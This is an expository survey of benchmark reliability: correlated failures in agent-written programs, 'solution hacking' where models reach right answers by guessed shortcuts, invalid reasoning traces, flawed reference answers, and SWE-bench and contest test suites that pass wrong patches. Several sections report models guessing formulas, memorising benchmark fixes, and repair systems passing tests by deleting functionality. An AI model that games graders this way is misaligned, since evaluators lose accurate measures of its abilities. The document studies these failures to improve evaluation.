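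Using a different model, or even a different programming language, does not make errors fully independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson had 27 people write the same missile-defence program. The people worked separately, but their programs often failed on the same inputs. In the new version, five agent systems with 23 models wrote the program in three languages. The researchers kept the 48 programs that passed 200 random tests and ran them on a million more.

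At least two programs failed on each of 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. The researchers traced many of these shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Programmers who misread the same sentence can write programs that produce the same wrong output, even if they never saw each other's work.

Agreement was still useful. Single programs failed on an average of 387 of the million inputs, while the majority output from groups of three programs was wrong on an average of 131. If the failures had been independent, that average would have been less than one.

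## How often is a correct answer reached by invalid reasoning?

Most benchmarks in mathematics and science grade only the final answer, so a written solution can get full credit even if the model guessed the decisive step. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, call this solution hacking. They define a hack as a solution that reaches the right final answer but replaces the skill being tested with a shortcut at an essential step, and whose reasoning doesn't independently establish the answer.

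They describe five common shortcuts.

| Shortcut | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Numerical search | closes in on a value by repeated calculation where the problem calls for a derivation |
| Enumeration | tries candidates, sometimes stopping at the first one that fits |
| Pattern guessing | extends a pattern from a few cases without proving it |
| Formula guessing | writes down a plausible or remembered formula, then fits or checks it |
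| Answer guessing | proposes an answer and checks only that it fits the conditions |

In one physics problem, a model had to find the shape of a hanging elastic rope that has no length when unstretched. The model got stuck analysing the tension, wrote that it had seen the result before, and answered that the shape is a parabola. This was correct and got full credit.

The same technique can be legitimate in another problem. For example, trying candidate roots of an equation is fine if that is an accepted method and the candidates cover every possibility.

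### How reliable the labels are

Ren and colleagues had PhD-level experts label 300 solutions by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Each solution had one expert labeller, who did not see the verdict of an earlier automatic check. The experts judged 35.2% to be hacks, with the highest rate in mathematics (45.9%) and the lowest in physics (26.5%). These rates don't estimate how often the models take shortcuts, because the researchers deliberately included many solutions that the check had flagged.

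For a larger comparison, they built a detector in which three models vote on each solution. It caught 63 of the 103 hacks the experts had found (61%) and wrongly flagged 32 of the 190 clean solutions (17%), so about a third of its flags were wrong. It agreed with the experts on 75.4% of the solutions, but labeling every solution clean would have matched them on 65%.

The detector missed hacks more often than it wrongly flagged other solutions, so Ren and colleagues treat all their rates as lower bounds. This is plausible on average, since a separate correction for the sampling also raised their estimates in all three subjects. But it may not hold for every model, because at the error rates above, false alarms outnumber misses whenever fewer than about 30% of the solutions are hacks.

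### Rates by difficulty and by model

The detector flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of solutions to contest problems, and 37.4% of solutions to questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions written by experts. These percentages include solutions with wrong answers. The textbook figure comes only from strong models, while the other two include weaker ones. With just the strongest model from each family, the rate still rises steeply, from 2.2% for textbook problems to 16.1% for contest problems and 26.3% for HLE.

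The share of right answers that the detector flagged is more useful for interpreting a score. Across eleven models, that share ranged from 8.2% to 44.1% on the contest and HLE problems.

| Model | Right answers | Right and not flagged | Share of right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 40.4% | 8.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 41.7% | 11.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 38.0% | 21.0% |
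| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5% | 11.0% | 28.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 5.7% | 44.1% |

GPT-4.1 is an older model that the researchers included as a weak reference. Nine of the eleven models fall between 8.2% and 23.9%. GPT-5.5 had the most right answers but ranks third if only unflagged answers count.

Gemini's low rate may be partly due to the voting rules. Gemini was one of the three judges, and no model judged its own work, so a solution by Gemini was flagged only if both other judges voted to flag it. For most models, two votes out of three were enough.

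The grader also accepted numbers within 5% of the reference answer. Under that rule, any number from about 221,510 to 244,826 would count as correct for the first Project Euler puzzle, whose answer is 233,168. Some of the answers marked correct may therefore be only close estimates of an exact number.

### Six consecutive primes

In one of Ren and colleagues' main examples, a model must find the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number N. The model took the sixth root of N, about 200,162, and tested the odd numbers from 200,130 to 200,200 for primality. It then multiplied runs of six primes until one product equalled N. The researchers call this a hack because the model searched for the answer instead of deriving it as intended, and verified only that its candidate matched the product.

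But checking that six primes multiply to N is conclusive, because a whole number has only one factorisation into primes. For example, suppose the product of three consecutive primes is 1001. The cube root of 1001 is about 10, and the primes near 10 include 7, 11 and 13. Since 7 × 11 × 13 = 1001, no other triple can work. Starting from the root is also sound, because the sixth root of a product of six different positive numbers always lies between the smallest and the largest.

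The example therefore doesn't meet the paper's own definition, which requires that the reasoning fail to establish the answer. At most, one can object that the solution skipped the skill the problem's author had in mind.

In another of the paper's examples, a model had to find a formula for a sequence that begins 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9. It guessed that the nth term is n times the golden ratio, about 1.618, rounded down, and noted that this fits the tenth term, 16. Using 1.6 instead of the golden ratio gives the same first twelve terms, but the thirteenth is 20 instead of 21. Both formulas fit every term the model mentioned, so its answer would be unjustified even if it were right.

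An unjustified method may well give a wrong answer next time, because nothing in the solution rules out the alternatives. A sound but unintended method gives a right answer, and the score is misleading only as a measure of the intended skill. The mathematician Jay Pantone reviewed solutions to two of his problems for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics run by the research group Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, he found both solutions valid but noted that they used numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a model that apparently found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, which let it skip much of the work.

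*Right Answer, Wrong Method* counts both justified and unjustified solutions in its percentages, though most of the flagged solutions are probably unjustified. Formula and answer guessing make up about 72% of the solutions flagged by majority vote. Numerical search and enumeration, which are the most likely to end in a conclusive check, make up about 11%. These shares are rough, because an earlier version of the detector matched the expert's shortcut labels only about half the time.

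### Telling models not to take shortcuts

If models can derive the answers they reach by shortcuts, banning shortcuts should produce more derived answers. Ren and colleagues tested this with prompts that required a derivation but let the model reply that it could not solve the problem rigorously.

The paper's introduction reports that the strictest prompt lowered accuracy on hard mathematics problems from 50.6% to 37.3%. The share of answers that were both correct and derived fell less, from 41.2% to 35.2%. The detailed results for mathematics show smaller drops, from 52.8% to 44.0% for accuracy and from 41.8% to 40.6% for derived answers. Across all three subjects, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3% and derived answers fell from 34.7% to 31.3%, while the models declined to answer 22.5% of the time.

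The researchers conclude that the models mostly could not derive the answers they had reached by shortcuts. However, the strictest prompt also told models to give up if any key step was a guess, which seems to have made them give up on some problems they could solve. With a milder prompt that allowed systematic enumeration where a problem calls for it, accuracy fell by only 1.7 points and derived answers rose from 34.7% to 35.1%. The small rise in derived answers still supports the researchers' conclusion, but the milder prompt makes the accuracy lost by banning shortcuts look smaller.

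### Solutions that software can check

Judges can disagree about what counts as a shortcut. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) avoids this disagreement by using iGSM, a set of computer-generated school mathematics problems. A typical problem gives the number of manatees in each salt marsh and the number of organs of each type a manatee has, sometimes in terms of other quantities, and the solver must find the number of organs per marsh. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts. The software that generates each problem also determines which quantities each step needs, so it can check a written solution line by line.

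The researchers trained a small model, with 124 million parameters, only on valid solutions to problems of up to 15 operations, then tested it on 4,096 problems at each of several lengths.

| Operations needed | Right answers | Right answers with an invalid solution | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 | 7.5% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 | 31.6% |

Even at 23 operations, a right answer was still good evidence of valid reasoning. The written solution was valid in 68% of the cases with a right answer and in 6% of those with a wrong one.

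Of the 750 invalid solutions at that length, 352 were too garbled for the software to parse. Another 377 used the wrong quantities in some step, and the researchers traced how these still reached the correct answer. In 234 of them, the mistake did not change the value, just as program C's wrong count does not change its result at n = 1000. In 119, a later multiplication by zero cancelled the wrong value. In 20, the wrong value carried through to the end, but the final answer still matched the correct one.

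Arithmetic modulo 23 makes it common to reach a correct answer by accident, because there are only 23 possible values and about 15% of the answers are zero. The 31.6% figure therefore can't be applied to problems with large answers, and Puduppully and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to leading models. The rise with length is more informative, because the model's written steps became less reliable on problems longer than those in its training, even though it had learned only from valid solutions and had no incentive to hide its reasoning.

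An invalid written solution doesn't prove that the model's internal computation was invalid. Models trained on solutions copied from unrelated problems never wrote a valid solution but still correctly answered 82% of the problems within the training range. A model trained to write only the answer got 88%, so models this small can evidently work out short problems without written steps. On problems with 15 operations, both kinds of model fell to 25% or less, while the model trained on valid solutions got 99%.

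Researchers disagree about how to interpret the text that larger models write. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out that this text may not reflect what happens inside the model. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI replies that the company's model reasons as a human would, and that some well-known critical results came from a quirk of models that are now obsolete. A grader can check whether a written solution establishes its answer without settling this disagreement, because the soundness of the written argument doesn't depend on how the model produced it.

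### One research problem in seven steps

The number theorist Bartosz Naskręcki wrote a problem for Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. His report *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, produced with the help of Claude Code, compares 11 runs of one model with the official solution. The report doesn't name the model, but Epoch AI credits GPT-5.4 with the first solution to his problem. To keep the problem secret, the report describes each step only by its role.

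| Step in the official solution | Runs that found it fully | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify a lower-dimensional structure | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| 2. Compute a key number describing the objects | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| 3. Recognise that the objects belong to a special class | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| 4. Derive a set of auxiliary objects | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 5. Express the count in terms of those objects | 1 | 5 | 5 |
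| 6. Work out which subsets meet the constraints | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 7. Use symmetry to simplify the final calculation | 1 | 1 | 9 |

One run gave the right answer, and it was the only one to find all seven steps, so by this scoring the model didn't skip any steps when it succeeded. All ten unsuccessful runs made at least partial progress on the first two steps, but only four completed both, and nine missed the last step entirely.

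The problem's design made a lucky answer unlikely. Research in Poland (2025) quotes Naskręcki as saying that the answer had to be a very large number so that a model could not guess it by accident. Three runs extrapolated from small cases, and their answers were 6.4% to 6.8% too high. They failed the exact comparison, but a slightly better guess would have passed under a 5% tolerance like the one in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*.

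The successful run found every step but did not prove them all. The model submitted a program instead of an analytic derivation, could not run that program on the target value during the session, and called its answer "our best guess".

The low success rate is already history. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026, gives that model's score on Tier 4 as 98%.

### Grading the whole proof

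Contest graders can avoid many of these problems by reading the whole argument. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) includes a strict version of the International Mathematical Olympiad's grading rules. A proof gets all seven points only if no key step is missing, every step is correct and the final answer is right. Anything less counts as incorrect. So on the same set of solutions, the share with full marks cannot exceed the share with right answers.

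The gap between models' scores on final answers and on proofs used to be very large. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 32% on FrontierMath, which checks final answers, when it could run Python. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* contrasted this score with the model's performance on IMO problems, which require proofs. The post's author knew of no recent IMO problem that the model could solve. Ren and colleagues also cite IneqMath, an older benchmark of inequalities on which the top models' accuracy fell substantially once graders checked every step.

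Models have since won gold medals at the IMO, where judges grade the full proofs, and in May 2026 an OpenAI model solved a famous open research problem, as Quanta Magazine notes. These successes show that leading models can write complete proofs, but not how often their other correct answers come with incomplete proofs.

The measured rate of invalid reasoning depends on how strict the grader is. When Ren and colleagues ran a checker that looks for errors in single steps, it flagged 53% of 117 correct solutions that used no shortcuts. It passed about 15% of 109 correct answers reached by hacks, because a search can be carried out without error. Counting every error as invalid reasoning would therefore reject many solutions whose main argument may be sound, and would still miss some guesses.

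### When the reference answer is wrong

Grading by the final answer can also mark sound work wrong. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review answers that graders had marked wrong on six physics benchmarks. On the three benchmarks drawn from public sources or comparable to them, the model was at fault in 4 of 152 cases. In the other 148, the question or its reference answer was defective, or the grader failed to recognise a right answer. One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written in the equivalent form √6P/18.

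GPT-5.6-Sol's score on the physics questions in HLE rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the review. Most of the rise came from removing defective questions, which cut the set from 202 to 116. Averaged over four attempts, the model had about 96 right answers before the review and about 91 after it. The physicists reviewed only questions that the model had failed on every attempt in a separate set of runs, so defective questions could have remained if the model's answer happened to match the reference answer.

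CMT-Benchmark, a set of problems about the theory of solids and liquids, gives a better comparison. The physicists kept 49 of its 50 questions and repaired 29 of them. With the same grader, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

Reference errors are common in mathematics too. Epoch AI originally estimated that about 1 in 20 FrontierMath problems contained an error. In May 2026, its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the correction released in June addressed errors in 42%.

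By Bayes' rule, these errors mostly change what a failure means. In the earlier example, 40% of programs were correct, wrong ones matched 0.1% of the time, and a matching program had a 0.9985 probability of being correct. If the grader also rejects 40% of the correct programs, that probability falls only to 0.9975, but a program that fails now has a 21% chance of being correct.

When a question's reference answer is wrong, a match is a bad sign, because the model must have made the same mistake as the question's author, recalled the published answer, or reached it by chance.

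### From derivations to programs

A shortcut that invalidates a derivation can still produce a correct program. In *Evaluating Grounded Reasoning by Code-Assisted LLMs for Mathematics*, Al-Khalili, Howell and Klakow (2025) examined programs that five models wrote for mathematics problems and sorted the programs by whether they used relevant mathematical ideas. They classed brute-force search as ungrounded, together with disorganised programs and programs that return a result without computing it. But the loop that adds the multiples of 3 or 5 one by one is correct, even though it is brute force. The search for six consecutive primes could also become a correct program if it took N as its input and widened its range until it found them. A program can also be correct without a proof, as in the colouring game, where the solver had only observed the repeating pattern.

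The main advantage of code is that anyone can rerun a program on new inputs. A written derivation usually deals with one problem, and a reader who doubts a step has to redo the mathematics. Suppose a model had guessed 1.6 for the sequence above. In a written solution, the first twelve terms would seem to support the guess well. A program using the same guess would return 20 for the thirteenth term, and comparing that with the sequence's own rule would expose the mistake. The program from Naskręcki's successful run could be tested in a similar way, since the model had used brute force on small cases, where the right counts are easier to establish.

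Rerunning a program tests the method only if the program implements it. If the model hardcoded a result from its reasoning trace, a reader has to check the method in the trace.

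## How often do test suites pass wrong programs, and what makes a suite better?

A test suite runs a program on many inputs, so it should catch more wrong programs than checking one final answer would. The number that still pass depends on the suite and the programs. Researchers have measured this number for several suites that people use to train and rank models.

### Two error rates

A suite's false acceptance rate is the share of wrong programs that pass it (w in Bayes' rule). Its false rejection rate is the share of correct programs that fail it (1 − a).

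Adding tests to a suite can lower its false acceptance rate but never raise it, because any program that failed the old suite also fails the larger one. For the same reason, adding tests can raise the false rejection rate but never lower it. That rate rises when a new test is faulty. For example, a test whose expected output at n = 9 is 23, which is program C's output, rejects program A, which is correct, and accepts C.

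A test can also be faulty because its input breaks the problem's rules, because it accepts only one of several valid outputs, or because a correct program can't finish it in time.

Many published "false positive rates" are the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which can be very different from the share of wrong programs that a suite accepts. Suppose a suite passes 8% of wrong programs and every correct one. If 400 of 1,000 programs are correct, it also accepts 48 of the 600 wrong ones, so 11% of the programs it accepts are wrong. If only 50 are correct, it accepts 76 wrong ones, and that share rises to 60%. The same suite therefore looks much worse when a weaker model writes the programs.

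### Early evidence

Researchers working on automatic program repair met this problem before language models could write useful code. GenProg, a repair system, deleted, copied and swapped statements in a C program until it passed its tests. In 2012, its developers reported that it had repaired 55 of 105 bugs. Qi and colleagues re-examined the patches in 2015 and found correct ones for only two of the bugs. Most of the others just removed functionality. Removing a feature stops it from failing, and the program still passes the tests if none of them needs it. Researchers now call a patch "plausible" if it passes the tests and "correct" if it fixes the bug. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same distinction to patches written by language models.

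*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes a similar problem in contest programming. The researchers made new tests for their dataset, CodeContests, by slightly changing existing inputs. For validation and testing, they also dropped problems with fewer than five hidden or generated tests, and problems whose tests all had the same output. The false positive rate fell from 62% to 4%. They separately counted "slow positives", which are programs that give the right outputs but would exceed the contest's time or memory limits.

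The new tests introduced errors of their own. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that for 35 of the 122 problems checked, some solutions that CodeContests lists as correct failed the dataset's own tests. Some problems allowed several correct outputs, but the tests accepted only one. Some of the changed inputs were invalid, such as a zero where the problem required a positive number.

In 2023, a project called EvalPlus gave the HumanEval problems about 80 times as many tests and also extended MBPP, a similar set of problems. Zhang (2026) reports in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* that MBPP averages 3.1 tests per problem and the extension averages 105.4. Some of the added tests and reference solutions were wrong too.

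### What a hundred more tests change

In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured both error rates on CodeContests problems, using programs people had submitted to the original contests. They were able to generate new tests for 257 of 300 randomly sampled problems, typically about a hundred per problem.

| | Original tests | With generated tests |
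|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs that pass, mean over problems | 8.27% | 2.11% |
| Wrong programs that pass, median problem | 0.60% | 0% |
| Problems where more than 5% of wrong programs pass | 81 | 27 |
| Correct programs that pass, mean over problems | 99.99% | 89.98% |

The low median shows that most of the original suites were good and a minority were very weak. On one problem, 62% of 1,753 wrong programs passed the original tests, but 6.6% passed after the researchers added new ones.

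The new tests also rejected programs that the dataset listed as correct, although some of these were actually wrong. On one problem, the tests rejected 26 wrong programs and three listed as correct, and the researchers found bugs in all three. On another, 88% of the correct programs failed, largely because the generated inputs were too big for them to finish in time. The figures in the table date from before the researchers removed faulty tests.

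If a program has a prior probability of 0.4 of being correct, passing the original tests raises that to 0.89, and passing the larger suite raises it to 0.97. But about 6% of the programs that fail the larger suite are correct, compared with almost none of those that fail the original tests.

Among programs that pass their tests, bug fixes seem to be wrong less often than code written from scratch. For *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), researchers planted bugs in working programs and asked models to repair them. They then submitted 216 patches, all of which had passed the benchmark's tests but differed from the original code, to the practice site LeetCode, whose full hidden test suite rejected four (1.85%). With so few rejections, the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 5%.

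The paper contrasts this with a rate of 6.5% for programs written from scratch for LiveCodeBench, a figure it quotes from Ma and colleagues and which is based on a sample of 101. No whole number out of 101 gives 6.5%, so this must be some kind of average, and the two rates may not be comparable. A difference would still make sense, because a repair starts from a nearly correct program and so has fewer places for a new mistake. The four rejected patches also rewrote more of the program, on average, than the accepted ones.

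### When the stronger suite is wrong

Many studies count a program as wrong if it passes the original test suite but fails a stronger one. Zhang checked how often such programs are actually wrong, as part of an experiment on training.

Zhang used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, on 250 MBPP problems with two rewards. One was for programs that passed the original tests, and the other was for programs that passed EvalPlus's extra tests. Zhang did five training runs of 400 steps with each reward and kept everything else the same. Zhang registered the main analysis in advance.

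In total, 2,821 programs passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Zhang wrote rules to separate the wrong programs from those that failed for another reason, such as an incorrect expected output, an invalid input, a different but reasonable convention or a time limit. Under the first version of the rules, 68.84% were classed as wrong. As the audit found more faulty tests, this fell to 59.91% and then to 47.57%, or 1,342 programs. The 95% interval for the final figure is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because many of the programs were for the same few problems. For two other small models, the shares were 45% and 63%, though the audit behind the 63% was the least thorough.

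About half of the programs that the stronger suite rejected were therefore not shown to be wrong. Other suites may be better or worse, but the number of rejections can be much higher than the number of wrong programs.

The weak tests did little measurable harm to training. On new problems, the model trained with the extra tests scored 0.20 percentage points higher than the one trained without them (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74). The rate of false acceptances stayed about the same throughout training, and the untrained model already made the same kinds of mistakes. Zhang concludes that the weak tests rewarded errors the model already made but did not teach it to exploit the tests. That might not hold for a larger model or a longer run. In about 12% of the groups of attempts in which at least one program passed, every passing program was wrong, so wrong code got all the reward.

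A check before training could predict which problems would have many false acceptances. Zhang had the untrained model write 16 programs for each problem and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On problems with at least one such program, 45.9% of the programs rewarded during training also failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the others. Someone who can't improve every suite could use this check to decide where to start.

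### Correct repairs that SWE-bench rejects

The tests in SWE-bench come from the code change that originally fixed each bug. The developers wrote them to check that one fix, so the tests can reject other fixes that work equally well.

In its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 tasks. Its model o3 had not solved these 138 consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked the problems they reported. OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks.

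| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| The tests require details of one particular implementation | 35.5% |
| The tests check functionality that the description leaves out | 18.8% |
| Other problems | 5.1% |

The auditors chose tasks that a model was having trouble with, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. That figure represents 82 tasks, so at least 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed.

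One of the flawed tasks comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Its function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. If p divides a, then x = 0 is a solution, but the function left it out. The task description asks only for this fix. But the original change resolved three separate bug reports and made the function work when p is not prime. The tests cover all three reports, so a model that does exactly what the description asks will fail.

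A model can still pass such a test if it has memorized the original change. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. It then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark's tasks, for up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced details of some original fixes or task descriptions. Given just a task's identifier, Gemini reproduced a fix to the pattern that Django uses to check usernames. The old pattern ended in `$`, which allowed a username to end with a line break, and the fix replaced this with `\Z`. GPT-5 could see the original fixes while it asked the questions, so another model checked whether it had revealed too much, and people reviewed the strongest examples.

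Overly strict tests therefore favour a model that remembers the original fix over one that works out a different but equally good fix.

OpenAI later audited the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while panels of five engineers per task judged 249 broken (34.1%). The two reviews differed most over tests that check too little. The engineers chose this problem more often than any other on 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

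A model can still pass a broken task. The best models were passing 80.3% of the benchmark by then, or about 587 tasks. Even if they passed every sound task, they must also have passed at least 56 broken ones by the agents' count, or 105 by the engineers'. Some broken tasks had tests that were too lenient, and the models may have met the requirements of others by luck or from memory.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) automated the search for overly strict tests. Two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each task's description and tests and judged whether every reasonable fix would pass. On tasks that people had already assessed, both models flagged 100 of 112 overly strict ones and 4 of 94 sound ones. They flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-bench Pro. In one flagged task, a Django date field crashes when someone enters a huge year.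 The description requires only that the crash stop, but the test also requires the result to be the exact text "0-0-0".

Claude then rewrote the flagged tests in SWE-bench Verified to be less strict. The researchers regraded 2,186 patches that had failed the original tests, and 61% passed. Some of these patches may still be wrong, because a looser test can accept bad patches. When the researchers had Claude loosen the tests for tasks that neither model had flagged, 29% of the patches that had failed passed.

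### Wrong repairs that SWE-bench accepts

Yu and colleagues looked for the opposite error, wrong patches that pass. They studied 11,041 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified, produced by 30 leading agents. When they strengthened the tests, 2,184 of the patches (19.78%) failed. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

In one task, Django has to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which can only hold text. The original fix converts the password to text first. The original tests only used passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. Those patches failed when Yu and colleagues added a test with passwords of other types. It is debatable whether this makes the patches wrong, because the task asks for a reorganisation of the code and its summary in the paper doesn't mention passwords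 stored as numbers. Aggarwal and Hu might call the new test too strict.

Earlier studies found fewer wrong patches. One of them, UTBoost, used a language model to write additional tests, which exposed 345 wrong patches in SWE-bench but strengthened only 10 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Another tool, PatchDiff, writes tests on which a patch and the original fix behave differently. A difference isn't always an error, since the task description may allow both behaviours. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two more studies. In one, 7.8% of the passing patches from three repair systems were wrong. They failed the developers' own tests, but SWE-bench passed them because of a flaw in its validation. In the other, researchers read 251 patches by an early agent and found that 12.75% had passed despite being wrong.

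The highest figure comes from *TestJack* (2026), which describes a method that writes new tests based on each submission. On three newer benchmarks for coding agents, these tests rejected 63.6% of the submissions that had passed the benchmarks' own tests. Yu and colleagues' method, which writes its tests in advance, rejected 8.5% of them. But a separate audit of each submission confirmed only about half of each method's rejections. The paper's figures imply that the audit rejected about 43% of the passing submissions.

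| Study | Passing programs examined | Share rejected | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Precise Debugging Benchmark* | 216 repairs of planted bugs | 1.85% | LeetCode's full test suite |
| cited in *What's in a Benchmark?* | patches from three systems on SWE-bench Verified | 7.8% | developers' own test suite |
| cited in *What's in a Benchmark?* | 251 patches from one early agent | 12.75% | people read the patches |
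| Yu and colleagues | 11,041 patches on SWE-bench Verified | 19.78% | tests written in advance |
| *TestJack* | submissions on three newer benchmarks | 63.6% | tests written for each submission |

These are shares of accepted programs, so they depend on the agents as well as the tests. Given Zhang's audit, I would treat the last two as upper estimates of the wrong patches these methods found, though the methods may have missed others.

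SWE-bench Verified passes some wrong patches and rejects some correct ones, and these errors partly cancel out in the average score. Yu and colleagues' tests lowered the average score of the 30 leading agents by 14.56 points. Counting the patches that passed Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests would add 6.6 to 12 points to the score of each of the 30 submissions they studied. An average score could therefore be roughly right even though the benchmark grades many tasks wrongly.

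### Generating valid tests

The simplest way to get more tests is to ask a model for inputs and expected outputs, but the outputs are often wrong. In *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026), 75.6% of a model's tests had the right expected output on one set of problems, and 70.8% did on another. At the higher rate, a correct program would pass a suite of ten such tests only about 6% of the time if the errors were independent.

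Chambon and colleagues instead asked a model only for inputs, and used programs that people had written to compute the outputs. They worked in four steps:

1. The model sees the problem and one correct solution, and writes a small program that generates random inputs. It does this ten times for each problem.
2. Each generator produces 15 inputs, a mixture of typical, small and extreme cases.
3. Up to ten correct solutions run on these inputs. The researchers keep the set if at least two solutions agree on all 15 outputs.
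4. They remove tests on which too many correct solutions fail or run out of time. They drop the whole problem if the new suite still passes more than 5% of the wrong programs or rejects more than 25% of the correct ones.

Some projects also use a validator, a program that checks each input against the problem's rules. If the problem is to sum the multiples of 3 or 5 below a given whole number, a validator would reject 2.5 as an input. Chambon and colleagues mention that when another project ran validators on CodeContests, only 67.1% of the tests made by changing existing inputs were valid.

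Generated tests are good at catching programs that fail on a reasonable share of ordinary or extreme inputs, like program C. They miss programs that fail only on inputs the generator is unlikely to produce, and errors shared by the solutions that supply the expected outputs. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) adds that tests written by models tend to catch the mistakes models make and miss typical human ones, such as letting a number grow too large for its type.

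### Inputs that expose slow programs

A program that is too slow, like the loop that adds the multiples of 3 or 5 one by one, can pass any number of small tests. CodeContests' original tests were so small that Chambon and colleagues' human solutions took an average of 0.088 seconds on them.

They therefore generated a second set of tests with inputs close to the largest size each problem allows. In the final training set, a typical one of these tests had 928 characters of input and output, compared with 36 for a typical correctness test. Large inputs expose slow algorithms, and they often expose programs that run out of memory or whose numbers overflow.

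Large inputs can still miss a slow program if its worst case needs an unusual structure. For example, a simple version of the sorting method quicksort always compares the other items with the first one in the list. It is fast on a large random list but very slow on one that is already sorted. A test suite with large inputs also still needs small special cases, such as an empty list.

The time limit matters too, because a strict one rejects correct programs. Chambon and colleagues kept some large tests on which most of the correct human solutions ran out of time, but they used those tests to reward speed. A suite that only checks correctness needs a limit that a reasonable solution can meet easily.

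### Testing the tests on wrong programs

Researchers can use the large archives of wrong programs on contest sites to find out how good a test suite is. *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) starts with a table of which wrong programs fail which tests. Here is a small example from the paper, with new labels.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
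| Program P | fail | pass | fail | pass |
| Program Q | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Program R | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Program S | pass | pass | pass | fail |

Q and R fail the same two tests, so the table contains only three patterns of failure. If we write 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, the table's rank, the number of linearly independent rows, is 3. Luo and colleagues point out that the patterns can always be told apart using a number of tests equal to the rank, such as tests 1, 2 and 4 here. Tests 3 and 4 are enough if we only want to reject all four programs.

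This holds only for programs in the table. A new wrong program might fail only test 3, and a suite of tests 1, 2 and 4 would accept it.

Luo and colleagues used the same idea to build TC-Bench, which evaluates methods of generating tests. They removed programs that failed more than 80% of a problem's tests, since almost any suite would catch those. From the rest, they chose a number of programs equal to the rank, with as little overlap as possible in the tests they failed. This left 9,347 wrong programs for 877 problems, less than 2% of the original submissions.

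The best combination, Claude 4 with a method called HardTests, rejected 63% of the wrong programs and passed the other 37%. HardTests uses correct programs to compute its expected outputs. Methods without access to a correct program rejected at most 36%.

A suite's measured rejection rate depends heavily on which wrong programs are used to test it. On 100 of the problems, one method rejected nearly all the wrong programs in the full archive but only a little over half of those in TC-Bench. Most of the wrong programs in the archive contain easy mistakes that many contestants make. A false acceptance rate such as Chambon and colleagues' 2.11% is therefore an average over many easy cases, and the suite may be much worse at catching subtle errors.

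Contestants are another source of tests. On Codeforces, they can "hack" a rival's program by finding a valid input that breaks it, and the Codehacks dataset collects these inputs. Each hack broke a program that its author thought was right, so hacks are good at exposing subtle bugs and slow worst cases. But they cover only mistakes that a rival noticed. Hacks and archived programs don't help much with a new problem that nobody has tried to solve, or with a mistake that no contestant has made.

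### Making wrong programs on purpose

Mutation testing evaluates a test suite without an archive. A tool makes small changes to a correct program to produce variants called mutants, and the tester counts how many the suite rejects. If a mutant passes, the tester looks for a test that rejects it.

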